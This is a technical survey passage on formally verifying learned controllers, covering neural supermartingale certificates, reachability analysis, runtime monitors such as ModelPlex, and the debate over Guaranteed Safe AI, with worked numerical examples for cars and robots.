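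Different certificates for the same system can give very different bounds. Suppose a robot is 1 m from its charger, and a staircase begins 10 m from the charger. At each step the robot moves 1 m towards the charger with probability 0.7 and 1 m away with probability 0.3. If the certificate V is the distance d in metres, it falls by 0.4 per step on average, starts at 1 and equals 10 at the staircase, so the robot reaches its charger safely with probability at least 90%. If V is instead 2.3^(d−1), it also starts at 1, its expected next value is 0.994 times its present value, and it is about 1,800 at the staircase. The bound then improves to 99.94%, close to the true probability of 99.97%. If the certificate is a neural network, training can search for a function like the second one without anyone having to think of it.

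### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues' program alternates between training and checking:

1. Train a controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together to satisfy the inequalities at a finite list of states.
3. Check the inequalities for all states.
4. If they hold, return the controller with its guarantee.
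5. If they fail somewhere, add the counterexamples to the list, refine the grid used for checking, and return to step 2.
6. If time runs out, return "Unknown".

Step 2 minimises a loss that measures how badly the networks violate the inequalities. For example, if V must be at most 1 at every starting state, a starting state where V is 1.3 has a violation of 0.3. The condition on the expected decrease involves both networks, so training can fix a violation by changing either the certificate or the controller's actions. The same loop can verify an existing controller if training updates only the certificate.

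A loss of zero does not prove that the certificate is valid, because training uses finitely many states and estimates the expected next value from a sample of disturbances. The checker computes guaranteed bounds by propagating intervals through the network, layer by layer. For example, if an input lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and the network multiplies it by 2, the result lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This lets the checker bound V over a whole cell of starting or unsafe states. The network's last layer can only produce positive numbers, so the checker doesn't need to verify separately that V is non-negative.

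Nobody knows a general formula for the expected output of a neural network with a random input, so the checker bounds this expected value too. It divides the range of the noise into intervals, finds an upper bound on V⁺ for each, multiplies each bound by the interval's probability, and adds the results. Suppose four intervals have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and V⁺ is at most 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 on them. The expected next value is then at most 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.1875 + 0.0875 = 0.6.

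### The grid check

The expected decrease must hold at infinitely many states, but the checker can evaluate it at only finitely many. As in the grid lemma, Lipschitz constants cover the states in between. Suppose every state is within τ of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Žikelić and colleagues require

E[V⁺] < V − τK, with K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1),

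at every relevant grid point. L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller.

K comes from comparing a grid point with a state at distance τ. The certificate's present value can be lower at that state by up to L_V·τ. The action can differ by up to L_π·τ, so state and action together can differ by up to (L_π + 1)·τ. The next state can then differ by up to L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and the certificate's value there by up to L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. Adding the two changes in the certificate's value gives τK. If the expected decrease at the grid point exceeds τK, the certificate also decreases in expectation at every state within distance τ.

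For L_V = 1, L_f = 1.1, L_π = 2 and τ = 0.01, K is 1.1 × 3 + 1 = 4.3, so V must fall by more than 0.043. With L_V = 5 and L_π = 10, V would have to fall by more than 0.655. Reducing that threshold to 0.043 would require a grid about 15 times finer in each direction, or about 230 times as many points in two dimensions. The loss therefore also penalises large Lipschitz constants in both networks.

A certificate cannot be arbitrarily flat, however, because it must rise from 1 at the starting states to λ at the unsafe ones. In one linear test system with two state variables, these sets are only 1.15 apart. A guarantee of 93.3% requires λ = 14.9 and therefore a slope of at least 12, and raising the guarantee to 99.9% increases the minimum slope to 869. Near the starting states, V is at most about 1 and cannot fall below 0, so τK must stay below about 1 there. If the other constants stay the same,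 the stronger guarantee needs a grid about 70 times finer in each direction. Refining only the cells where the check fails saves some of this work.

A sharper theorem would allow a smaller λ. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, proved one for certificates whose expected value shrinks by a factor γ at each step. If no step moves the state farther than Δ, the probability of success is at least

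1 − γᴺ/λ, where N = (λ − 1)/(L_V·Δ), rounded down.

The system needs at least N steps to raise V from 1 to λ, and by then the expected value of V has shrunk by a factor of γᴺ. For γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1 and L_V = 5, λ = 100 gives a calculated bound of 99.87% instead of 99%.

The theorem is correct, but these numbers cannot occur in the environment they are meant for, a square with sides of length 3. No two points in it are more than 6 apart, so a certificate with L_V = 5 can rise by at most 30, not by 99. A steeper certificate makes N smaller. N cannot exceed the distance from the starting states to the unsafe ones divided by Δ. If that distance is 1, N is at most 10, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on the failure probability shrinks by only about a tenth.

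### Results in two dimensions

The 2022 experiments used three simulated systems with two state variables each: the linear system, an inverted pendulum, and an agent that must steer between two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the program had a three-hour time limit.

For comparison, Žikelić and colleagues trained a ranking supermartingale, which does not account for the unsafe states, and then measured how high its values were in those states. This is like using plain distance in the robot example. In a second experiment, they started from controllers they had deliberately undertrained, using 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100.

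| System | Ranking supermartingale | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Undertrained controller, fixed | Undertrained controller, retrained in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The last two columns are the best evidence for training both networks together. No certificate was found for any of the three controllers when they were fixed, but two became certifiable once the loop could change them. The pendulum's failure shows that the loop still needs a decent controller to start from. On the linear system, the worse starting controller led to the higher bound, so differences of a few percentage points are probably due to luck in training.

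A guarantee of 93.3% allows a failure on up to one run in 15. About 300 simulated runs without a failure would bound the failure probability at 1% with 95% confidence, but that bound would apply only to starting states drawn in the same way as the tested ones, while the certificate's guarantee applies to every starting state.

The 2023 paper covered a longer task, in which an agent must cross a nine-room building without touching a wall while random noise disturbs every step. When Žikelić and colleagues applied the 2022 method to the whole journey, the learned controller sometimes hit a wall and the program found no certificate. They then divided the journey into moves between rooms, with a separate controller, certificate and four-hour limit for each. A program combined the successful moves into a route to the target.

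The guaranteed probabilities multiply along a route. The agent moves from its starting room to the room above with probability at least 72.3%, and from there to the centre room with probability at least 72.2%, so the guarantee for both moves is only 52.2%. The complete route has a third move, which lowers the guarantee further. Splitting a journey into smaller steps does not always help. For a journey along the bottom row, a single controller achieved a bound of 57.7%, while the bounds for the two halves multiply to 53.6%. The combined controller never touched a wall in the simulated runs shown in the paper, so the bounds may be far below its real performance.

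### Certificates as the goal of training

In the learner-verifier loop, training and checking use different calculations, so a certificate can reach zero training loss and still fail verification. Kong, Escobar and colleagues removed this mismatch in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) by training directly on the checker's bounds. Their program divides the state space into cells and calculates the worst possible violation of each inequality in each cell. The loss is the weighted sum of these violations, so when it reaches zero, the inequalities hold everywhere and no separate verification is needed.

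They applied this to stochastic differential equations, in which noise acts continuously instead of once per step. With one state variable, such an equation has the form dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw, where f is the drift, g is the strength of the noise and w is Brownian motion. The expected rate of change of V is then

f·V′ + ½·g²·V″,

and it must be negative outside the target and unsafe sets. The second term appears because random movements in both directions raise the average of a function that curves upwards. For V = x², f = −x and g = 0.5x, the rate is −2x² + 0.25x² = −1.75x², so V falls. With g = 1.5x, the rate is +0.25x² and the check fails. But V = |x| has no curvature away from zero, so it still falls at the rate |x|. The system was fine, and only the candidate was wrong.

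Because the number of cells can grow very quickly, the program splits only those with the largest violations and merges neighbours that satisfy the inequalities comfortably. Kong and colleagues compared it with a 2025 method by Grigory Neustroev and others that trains first and verifies afterwards. The threshold was 95% in every case. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard test system that can have any number of dimensions and whose noise grows with the state.

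| System with a given controller | Dimensions | 2025 method | Training on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 129 s | 423 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s | 14 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | out of memory | 640 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | not run | 4,241 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | not run | 114,282 s |

The last figure is almost 32 hours, 27 times as long as for four dimensions. Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for systems with up to three dimensions. The hardest was a model of NASA's XV-15 tiltrotor aircraft, which had to change from near-hovering to forward flight. This took about 23 hours and 167,411 cells. All their simulated runs with the trained controllers succeeded, though the certificates guaranteed only 95%.

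For ten dimensions, they resorted to the scenario approach. They froze every layer of the certificate except the last, which turned the remaining problem into a linear program, and imposed the inequalities at a million random states. After 94 seconds, they could state with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the inequalities hold except on a set of states with probability at most 0.00013. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting success probability of 99.9994% follows only if the inequalities also hold in this exceptional set, into which the controller may steer the system.

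Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many algorithms estimate a *value function*, the total discounted reward that a controller will collect from each state. Suppose the system stays in the target once it gets there, earns 1 point for each step it spends there, and has a discount factor γ of 0.9. The value is 10 in the target, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, a function that falls with every step towards the target.

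*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It covers requirements of the form "if the system keeps returning to A, it also keeps returning to B", for example that a robot that keeps patrolling must also keep recharging. Combinations of these requirements can express everything that temporal logic can. The theorem holds for continuous states too, but it assumes that the controller already meets the requirement with probability 1 and, for one of its two reward schemes, that the expected time to reach the rewarded states has a uniform bound. It also concerns the exact value function, whereas learning in continuous control produces only an approximation. The experiments used a finite grid world, where the values could be calculated by solving equations. For a car, the theorem therefore suggests that the learned value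 function is a good first candidate for a certificate, but it still has to be checked.

### Enclosing every trajectory

Engineers can also check a trained network without a certificate. *Reachability analysis* calculates, step by step, sets that contain every state the system can reach. It requires the dynamics and the network's weights, but no further training. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe up to the last step calculated.

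The main difficulty is that the sets grow. In the earlier example, a car's speed deviation follows x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.5u, and the controller u = −0.8x halves it at every step. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, so u lies between −0.8 and 0.8. A crude analysis combines these two ranges and concludes that x⁺ lies between −1.3 and 1.3. It ignores the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps, its set extends from −13.8 to 13.8, while the true deviation is below 0.001 in magnitude.

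Better tools track how u depends on x. With the exact dependence, the set shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. Since this lies inside the original set, the deviation can never leave the original set, and the guarantee holds for unlimited time. For a real network, a tool can only approximate the dependence, and the remaining error may prevent any later set from fitting inside the original. The guarantee then covers only the steps that were calculated. Annual competitions compare these tools, and a later section gives their results.

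### Proving that a network stays inside an envelope

VerSAILLE (Teuber et al., 2024) uses an envelope's monitor as the specification for a network verifier, as described in the previous section. If the network satisfies the monitor's condition in every state of the envelope's invariant, the envelope's safety proof, which holds for unlimited time, also covers the trained controller.

The network verifier considers only one decision at a time. Errors cannot accumulate over time, because no part of the argument follows a trajectory.

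Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, however, and the car may accelerate at speed v only if its gap exceeds

0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/10,

with the values used earlier and no disturbance. Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, bridges this difference for networks made of linear pieces. It replaces a curved condition by linear approximations on small regions, runs an existing verifier on each, and examines any apparent counterexample with exact arithmetic.

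For speeds between 18 and 22 m/s, a straight line through the two end points of the curve lies on or above it. At 20 m/s, the line requires a gap of 54.75 m, while the true limit is 54.35 m. If the verifier proves that the network accelerates only above the line, the network also accelerates only above the curve. If the network accelerates at a gap of 54.6 m at that speed, the linear check fails, but the action is permitted under the exact formula. Halving the range of speeds reduces the largest error from 0.4 m to 0.1 m. Mosaic is sound and complete for polynomial conditions on such networks, so it eventually either proves the condition or finds a real violation.

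Teuber and colleagues tested the method on adaptive cruise control and on neural networks from the ACAS X family, which issue climb and descend advisories to pilots. For some of the aircraft scenarios, they proved safety for unlimited time. For others, they found the networks unsafe and listed every region of counterexamples. This list is more useful for repairing a network than a single failed simulation, because it shows how far each problem extends. They also report that the method clearly outperformed existing tools for closed-loop verification.

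VerSAILLE can verify a network only where an envelope exists, so someone must already have written the equations and found the invariant. A network that violates the envelope may also still be safe. For example, it might accelerate slightly too early but always brake hard afterwards, which could be safe overall, yet the method would reject it. A certificate trained together with the controller can adapt to such behavior, but every controller then needs a new proof.

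### Known dynamics

Training a certificate removes the need for human insight, but it still requires a model of the system. Žikelić and colleagues' program takes as input the dynamics, a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics and the exact distribution of the noise. The equations need not be polynomial or have a known solution, so they are easier to provide than a model for KeYmaera X. The program still has to calculate where each action leads from each grid point to check that the certificate's value decreases in expectation.

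The assumed distribution of the noise needs particular scrutiny, because a tight certificate may depend heavily on it. Suppose the robot near the staircase actually moves towards its charger with probability 0.6, not 0.7. The exponential certificate then rises by 18% per step on average, so it no longer proves anything. The true probability of success is 99.1%, so the earlier guarantee of 99.94% is false. Plain distance still falls by 0.2 per step on average, so its guarantee of 90% still holds. Training for the highest possible bound favours the fragile certificate, unless the designer requires the inequalities to hold for a range of distributions. A later section covers errors in the model, including how to use a certificate as a check while the machine runs.

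### When no certificate appears

An answer of "Unknown" means the program has not determined whether the controller is safe. The controller may be unsafe, but the network may also be too small, the training may have got stuck, or the grid may be too coarse. A counterexample from the loop is only a state where one candidate violates an inequality, unlike the concrete failing trajectory that a reachability tool gives.

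Sometimes a property holds but no certificate of the chosen kind exists. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a gambler who bets 1 dollar at a time on a fair coin until he falls into debt. This happens with probability 1, but the expected number of bets is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would imply a finite expected number, by the same argument that gave 1/ε above, so none exists.

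A set of certificate conditions is *complete* if every system that meets the requirement has a certificate that satisfies them. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues established the first complete conditions with ordinary numerical certificates for all temporal-logic requirements on systems with countably many states. For requirements that hold only with some probability, the conditions can prove a bound as close to the true probability as desired. Their main step, which divides a requirement into staying within certain regions and eventually reaching them, also works for continuous states. But the complete conditions they use for reaching a region are available only for countable state spaces, so the result does not yet extend to systems with continuous states, such as cars and aircraft.

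Completeness would also not guarantee that training finds a certificate. A network of the chosen size may be unable to represent any certificate that exists, and gradient descent may miss one that the network could represent. Kong and colleagues prove that if a network strictly satisfies the inequalities, a fine enough partition will confirm it, but they do not claim that training will find weights that satisfy them.

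### Trusting the checker

The guarantee depends on the checker, which can err in two ways. It can report counterexamples that are not real, which wastes rounds of training. Kong and colleagues note that this can happen with solvers such as dReal, which decide formulas only to within a chosen tolerance. The checker can also overlook a real counterexample, in which case the guarantee may be false.

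Rounding can cause such an oversight. The proof behind the grid check assumes exact arithmetic, but neural network software usually calculates with about seven significant digits. At most grid points, rounding errors are too small to affect whether the required fall of 0.043 is met, but the proof must also hold at the point that comes closest to failing. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up solves the problem if the program does so throughout.

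A mistake in a formula could do more damage. To bound the expected next value, the checker must weight each interval of noise by its probability. Chatterjee and colleagues' printed formula uses the interval's size instead, as does the one in the appendix to the 2022 paper. If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and V⁺ is always 1, the true expected value is 1, but the formula gives an "upper bound" of 0.1. A checker that used it could accept a certificate whose expected value rises. The program presumably uses the probabilities. The 2022 paper's main text describes the correct weighting, and with the noise in its experiments, the printed formula would overestimate the expected value so much that hardly any certificate could pass. KeYmaera X guards against such mistakes with a small core that checks every proof step, whereas a user of a neural certificate has to trust the numerical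 code that accepted it.

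## What remains of a guarantee when the model is wrong

Even a flawless checker confirms only that a guarantee follows from its assumptions. With each of the approaches so far, engineers don't have to trust the learned controller, but they do have to trust something else. Researchers disagree about which assumption is safest, and much of that disagreement is about how to detect a false assumption and what would still hold if one were false.

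| Guarantee | What engineers must trust | What would reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | New drives resemble the tested ones | Many more failures than the bound allows |
| Known rate of change | The Lipschitz constant L | Two outcomes that differ by more than L times the distance |
| Known form of equation | The list of terms | Data that no choice of coefficients fits |
| Explicit model | The equations and the disturbance bounds | A movement that the equations rule out |
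| Certificate for a random system | The dynamics and the noise distribution | A certificate value that doesn't fall on average |

Observations can refute any of these assumptions but cannot confirm one for every state and every future day. Some errors show up much sooner than others. Equations of motion predict where the car will be half a second from now, so one measurement can contradict them. An error in a violation probability takes longer to detect. If a controller passes 13,809 test drives and then crashes on its first day in service, that crash is still compatible with a violation probability of 0.001.

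### Checking the physics at every cycle

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, turned such predictions into a runtime monitor. Their method derives the action monitor described earlier and also a second formula, which compares consecutive measurements with the equations. Suppose the car has position p and speed v when the controller chooses acceleration a, and position p⁺ and speed v⁺ after t seconds. If the disturbance d stays constant in between, the equations require

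v⁺ = v + (a + d)·t and p⁺ = p + (v + v⁺)·t/2.

The car has no sensor for d, but its computer can solve the first equation for it:

d = (v⁺ − v)/t − a.

The movement fits the model if this value lies within the bounds on d, the position satisfies the second equation, and no more than T seconds have passed.

If d can be anything between −1 and 1 m/s², the car's speed after half a second of braking from 20 m/s should be between 17 and 18 m/s. If the brakes have overheated and deliver only 3 m/s², the speed is 18.5 m/s and the implied disturbance is 2 m/s², so the monitor rejects this movement after a single cycle.

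Comparing the car's motion with the model's equations can detect a mismatch while the car still has plenty of room to stop. Simpler monitors would react later. A check that the car is still short of the obstacle fails only at collision, and a check of the loop invariant fails only once the car may be unable to stop.

Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the car starts in an allowed state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the car is safe at each of those measurements. The theorem requires only that the model has fitted the current drive so far, not that it is right in general, and the car's computer can check this fit.

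In practice the monitor needs some tolerance. Suppose a gust pushes the braking car forward at 1 m/s² for a quarter of a second and then holds it back equally hard for another quarter. The average disturbance is zero, but the car ends about 6 cm farther than the second equation allows. An exact monitor would report this harmless gust as an error in the model. Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors for idealised models would switch to the fallback controller rather often.

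### Alarms that come too late

The monitor can compare only past movements with the model. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 52 m from the obstacle, and its brakes have overheated. The worst-case braking distance in the model is 50 m, so the proof covers braking. The car brakes, and half a second later the monitor reports that the brakes are too weak. The controller can do nothing more, because the brakes are already fully applied. With a deceleration of 3 m/s², the car needs about 67 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at roughly 9 m/s.

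The monitor could not have raised the alarm before the car braked. Measurements taken while the car accelerates contain no information about its brakes, so a model can fit every measurement for an hour and still be wrong about braking, the action that matters in an emergency.

Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is a third formula, the *prediction monitor*, which uses a second, wider bound on how far the real motion may deviate from the model. Before the car carries out an action, the monitor checks whether the car would still satisfy the invariant one cycle later, even with the largest deviation within that bound. If not, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

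For example, suppose the disturbance normally stays below 1 m/s² but can reach 2 m/s² for one cycle. At 20 m/s, the car may then accelerate only if the gap exceeds 71 m, compared with 68.2 m before. Allowing a disturbance of 2 m/s² for the whole drive would raise the required gap to about 91 m, so the prediction monitor is much less restrictive. However, it protects only against a deviation that ends once the fallback controller takes over. If the brakes stay weak, the fallback is also weaker than the proof assumes, and the engineer has to put the lower braking value into the model.

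The second bound is another assumption that someone must justify. Mitsch and Platzer accept this and say that guarantees are impossible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from its model. Without a bound, the alarm still allows the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage, but that attempt is not guaranteed to work.

### Learning outside the model

Justified Speculative Control stops restricting the learner's actions when the motion monitor fails, and its safety theorem then no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer tested this in their simulated cruise control by adding a fault that, with a probability of 5%, shifted the distance between the cars by two units, which the model does not allow.

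After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from 5 of the 12,848 starting states, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,561. The monitored policy also fell behind the leading car from 96% of the starting states, which partly explains why it crashed so rarely, since a car that is far behind has room to absorb a jump of two units.

Fulton and Platzer also tried to steer the learner back to conditions that the model describes. They replaced the monitor's yes-or-no output with the distance between the predicted and observed states, and rewarded the learner for reducing that distance whenever the monitor's check had failed.

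| Perturbation rate | Crashing states, no guidance | Crashing states, graded monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

They conclude that the graded monitor helps more as the perturbations grow. The trend is in that direction, but a difference of seven crashes could easily be due to chance.

Behaviour can also be unsafe when the prediction error is small. On ice, a car moves almost exactly as the model predicts if it coasts at constant speed, but not if it brakes. A learner rewarded only for matching the model would therefore tend to coast towards an obstacle instead of braking.

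### Several candidate models

Engineers can often list the ways in which a model might be wrong, such as a dry or an icy road. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use such a list to keep the guarantee when they don't know which model is right. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof, action monitor and motion monitor.
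2. After every action, discard the models that cannot explain the observed movement.
3. Find the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
4. Let the learner choose one of these actions, carry it out, update the learner, and return to step 2.

Suppose the car has two candidate models. In the dry-road model, the brakes slow the car at 5 ± 1 m/s², and in the ice model, they slow it at 2 ± 0.5 m/s². The ice model also limits the disturbance during acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

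| At 20 m/s | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed to brake safely | 50 m | 133 m |
| Gap needed to accelerate safely | 68 m | 161 m |
| Speed after braking for 0.5 s | 17 to 18 m/s | 18.75 to 19.25 m/s |

At 150 m from the obstacle, only braking is safe under both models. If half a second of braking slows the car to 17.6 m/s, this rules out the ice model, and the car may accelerate under the dry-road model. If it slows the car only to 19 m/s, this rules out the dry-road model, and the ice model's proof applies from then on.

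The safety theorem assumes that one model in the set is accurate. That model's motion monitor accepts every real movement, so step 2 never discards the model. Every action from step 3 is therefore safe under the accurate model, and that model's proof covers the whole drive, even if nobody finds out which model is accurate.

Requiring safety under every model can be very restrictive, so Fulton and Platzer also let the learner run experiments. With some probability, the learner chooses only among permitted actions for which the models predict different results. Braking is such an action here because the two speed ranges in the table do not overlap. Accelerating is a poor experiment because the predicted ranges overlap, at 20.5 to 21.5 m/s for the dry-road model and 20.75 to 21.25 m/s for the ice model.

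Fulton and Platzer prove that the set of candidate models eventually shrinks to the accurate one if, in every state and for each wrong model, there is a safe action that would rule that model out. If the learner has a 0.1 probability at each step of taking an action that rules out a particular wrong model, that model has about a 0.5% chance of remaining after 50 steps.

Without that condition, a learner can lose its only chance to distinguish the remaining models. In their counterexample, the candidates are x′ = 0, x′ = 5 and x′ = x, and the learner can set x to 1 only at the first step. Doing so would distinguish all three models. If the learner sets x to 0 instead, it can refute x′ = 5, but x stays at 0 under both of the other models, so the learner can never tell them apart.

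The method needs at least one action that is safe under every remaining model. At 20 m/s and 100 m from the obstacle, even braking is unsafe under the ice model, so no action qualifies. Adding candidate models makes it more likely that one is accurate, but also that the car has no permitted action.

The accurate model must also stay accurate. A car that has ruled out the ice model on a dry road no longer allows for ice when it reaches a frozen bridge. Fulton and Platzer's variant for tasks with several stages restores the full set of models at the start of each stage, provided that every possible end state of one stage is a safe starting state for the next. If the observations rule out every candidate model, step 3 imposes no restrictions, and the guarantee lapses as it does in Justified Speculative Control.

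Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that produce candidate models by changing a model's equations, controller and proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations and tightens the conditions for each action accordingly. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. A third learns linear equations from recorded data and derives a controller and a proof from them.

In a test on a cruise control whose real acceleration was an unknown multiple of the commanded one, the method caused no crashes over 1,000 training episodes. Justified Speculative Control, which had only one model, caused 204 and earned less reward. The multiple stayed constant within each episode, and the candidate models were assumed to include the true one. The result therefore confirms the theorem but does not test that assumption.

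### A highway study in simulation

The researchers in these experiments introduced modelling errors deliberately, but Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) came across theirs by accident in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They proved that a car on a highway never hits the car in front if it starts far enough behind and its controller stays inside an envelope, even if the car in front can change its acceleration at any moment. The required distance depends on the rear car's weakest braking and the front car's strongest. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 6 m/s² or less, the gap must be at least 37.5 m.

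A neural network trained in highway-env, a widely used driving simulator, never crashed in 1,000 runs. By the zero-failure formula, its crash probability per run is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, in traffic like the simulator's.

However, a network verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network violated the envelope. Trajectories sampled from these regions included 538 crashes. The problem had not appeared in simulation because the simulator's other cars follow a model designed to study congestion and rarely or never brake. Prebet and colleagues made the front cars brake more often and repeated the test, with and without protection.

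| Front cars | Network alone | Monitor with backup controller | Learner limited to safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 | 0%, reward 16.72 | 0%, reward 17.63 |
| Braking more often | 99.6% crashes, reward 5.44 | 0%, reward 16.47 | 0%, reward 16.47 |

The monitor's model allowed for braking that the training simulator almost never produced, so the monitor still worked when the traffic changed. In the default traffic, the backup controller reduced the reward by about 5%.

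Next, Prebet and colleagues trained a smaller network in traffic where front cars made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with braking traffic, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of violations, and sampling states from those regions again produced thousands of crashes. When they made the car brake in those states instead of following the network, most of the crashes disappeared. But 181 remained in default traffic and 40 in braking traffic, although the proof implied that braking should have prevented them.

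They traced these to how the simulator calculates motion. It uses Euler's method, which advances the cars in small steps as if their speed were constant during each step. A car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If each step uses the speed at its start, the method gives 41 m with ten steps per second and 40.1 m with 100. A car with 40.5 m of room therefore crashes in the first simulation and stops in time in the second.

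Prebet and colleagues also found that the "faster" command in the highway-env simulator could make the car brake. The command raises a target speed, and if the car is already travelling faster than the new target, a low-level controller slows it down. The simulator also seemed to start its runs from only a small part of the permitted states. They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

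The study makes a strong case against relying on a clean record in simulation. It provides less support for the verified model, because it compared that model only with a simulator and not with a real highway.

### When a single step proves nothing

A motion monitor with fixed bounds can reject a model after one measurement outside those bounds, but in a random system a single surprising step may be bad luck. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem for certificates whose value must fall on average. Over one run of the real system, its monitor accumulates evidence that the value is no longer falling as it should.

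The monitor tests the certificate's condition with a betting game. It starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. Before each step, it stakes a fraction λ of its money, and afterwards it multiplies the total by 1 + λW. The score W is positive if the certificate's value did worse than the condition allows, and it is never below −1. If the condition holds, W is at most zero on average, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

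The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most δ, no matter how long the system runs. For a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, δ is 0.01 and the total must grow from 1 to 100 to trigger an alarm.

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts 10 m from its target. In the model, the robot moves 1 cm forwards with probability 3/4 at each step and slips 1 cm backwards with probability 1/4. The certificate is its distance from the target, which should fall by half a centimetre per step on average. A forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4, so the average score under the model is zero. The real path has a hill between 7 m and 3 m from the target, where the robot slips more often.

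Suppose the robot slips half the time on the steepest part of the hill. A monitor that stakes everything at each step multiplies its money by 0.75 after a forward step and by 1.75 after a slip, so its money typically grows from 1 to 100 in about 34 steps. But if it had also staked everything at each of the roughly 600 steps before the hill, it would have had almost nothing left when the robot got there. The monitor therefore combines several accounts that can begin betting at different times. Giacobbe and colleagues report that giving more weight to recent observations and to those from nearby states improves detection of such local problems.

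The false-alarm bound does not limit missed or late alarms. The monitor can test only the states the robot visits, and 34 steps may be too long to wait if the danger is close. An alarm does not mean that the robot will fail. In this example, the proof no longer applies, but the robot still reaches its target with probability 1 because it never drifts backwards on average.

### Errors in what the car sees

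All these monitors compare a model with measurements, which can also be wrong. A proof can allow for sensor errors that stay within known bounds. Suppose the car measures its position to within 1 m and its speed to within 0.5 m/s. It must assume it is 1 m closer to the obstacle and 0.5 m/s faster than its sensors indicate. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, the gap it needs before it may accelerate rises from 68.2 m to 72.1 m.

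The same errors make it harder to check the physics. The computer calculates the disturbance from two speed readings half a second apart, so the result can be off by 2 m/s². To avoid false alarms, the monitor must accept any value between −3 and 3 m/s², so it may miss the overheated brakes, whose true disturbance is 2 m/s². Comparing readings farther apart reduces the error, but guaranteeing detection takes just over two seconds of braking, during which the car travels about 34 m.

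The US patent *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021) covers monitors that allow for sensor uncertainty and actuator disturbances. It claims provable safety when a fallback controller reacts to the monitors' alarms.

Engineers can justify an error bound for a wheel-speed sensor through calibration and knowledge of how the device works. Justifying one for a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images is much harder. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer described formally specifying correct perception as an open problem. Nobody has an equation that determines from the pixels whether an image contains a pedestrian. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

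The network's errors may also have no useful upper limit. An allowance of a metre or two does not help if the network misses a pedestrian 30 m away. Conformal prediction can bound how often large errors occur, but only for images like those used for calibration. A set of candidate models does not help with a missed object, but it does help when the network detects an object and cannot identify it, because the car can allow for both a parked bicycle and a moving one.

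### Can anyone model an open environment?

The same questions arise in a wider dispute about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers should provide quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, especially autonomous or safety-critical ones. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The verified car is a small example of this design. Seshia, who in 2017 had doubted whether anyone could list all the variables for rush-hour traffic, co-wrote the paper.

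Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, not the physical world. He argued that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well enough, and that nobody could measure the initial conditions such a model would need. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, answered this and other criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She defended guarantees that hold relative to a model, and argued that the model can be useful without being a perfect copy of the world.

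Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor treats the deployed system as a black box and can still detect that a certificate has failed, although someone needed a model to construct that certificate. Fulton and Platzer therefore go too far in calling explicit models the only lifeline when reality deviates from the assumptions, on the grounds that the deviation is impossible to detect without one.

Dickson is right that no proof can establish that its own model is accurate. But a safety model only needs to include the real behaviour among those it allows, not predict it exactly. It is hard to choose bounds that are wide enough to cover the real disturbances and narrow enough to leave the machine useful.

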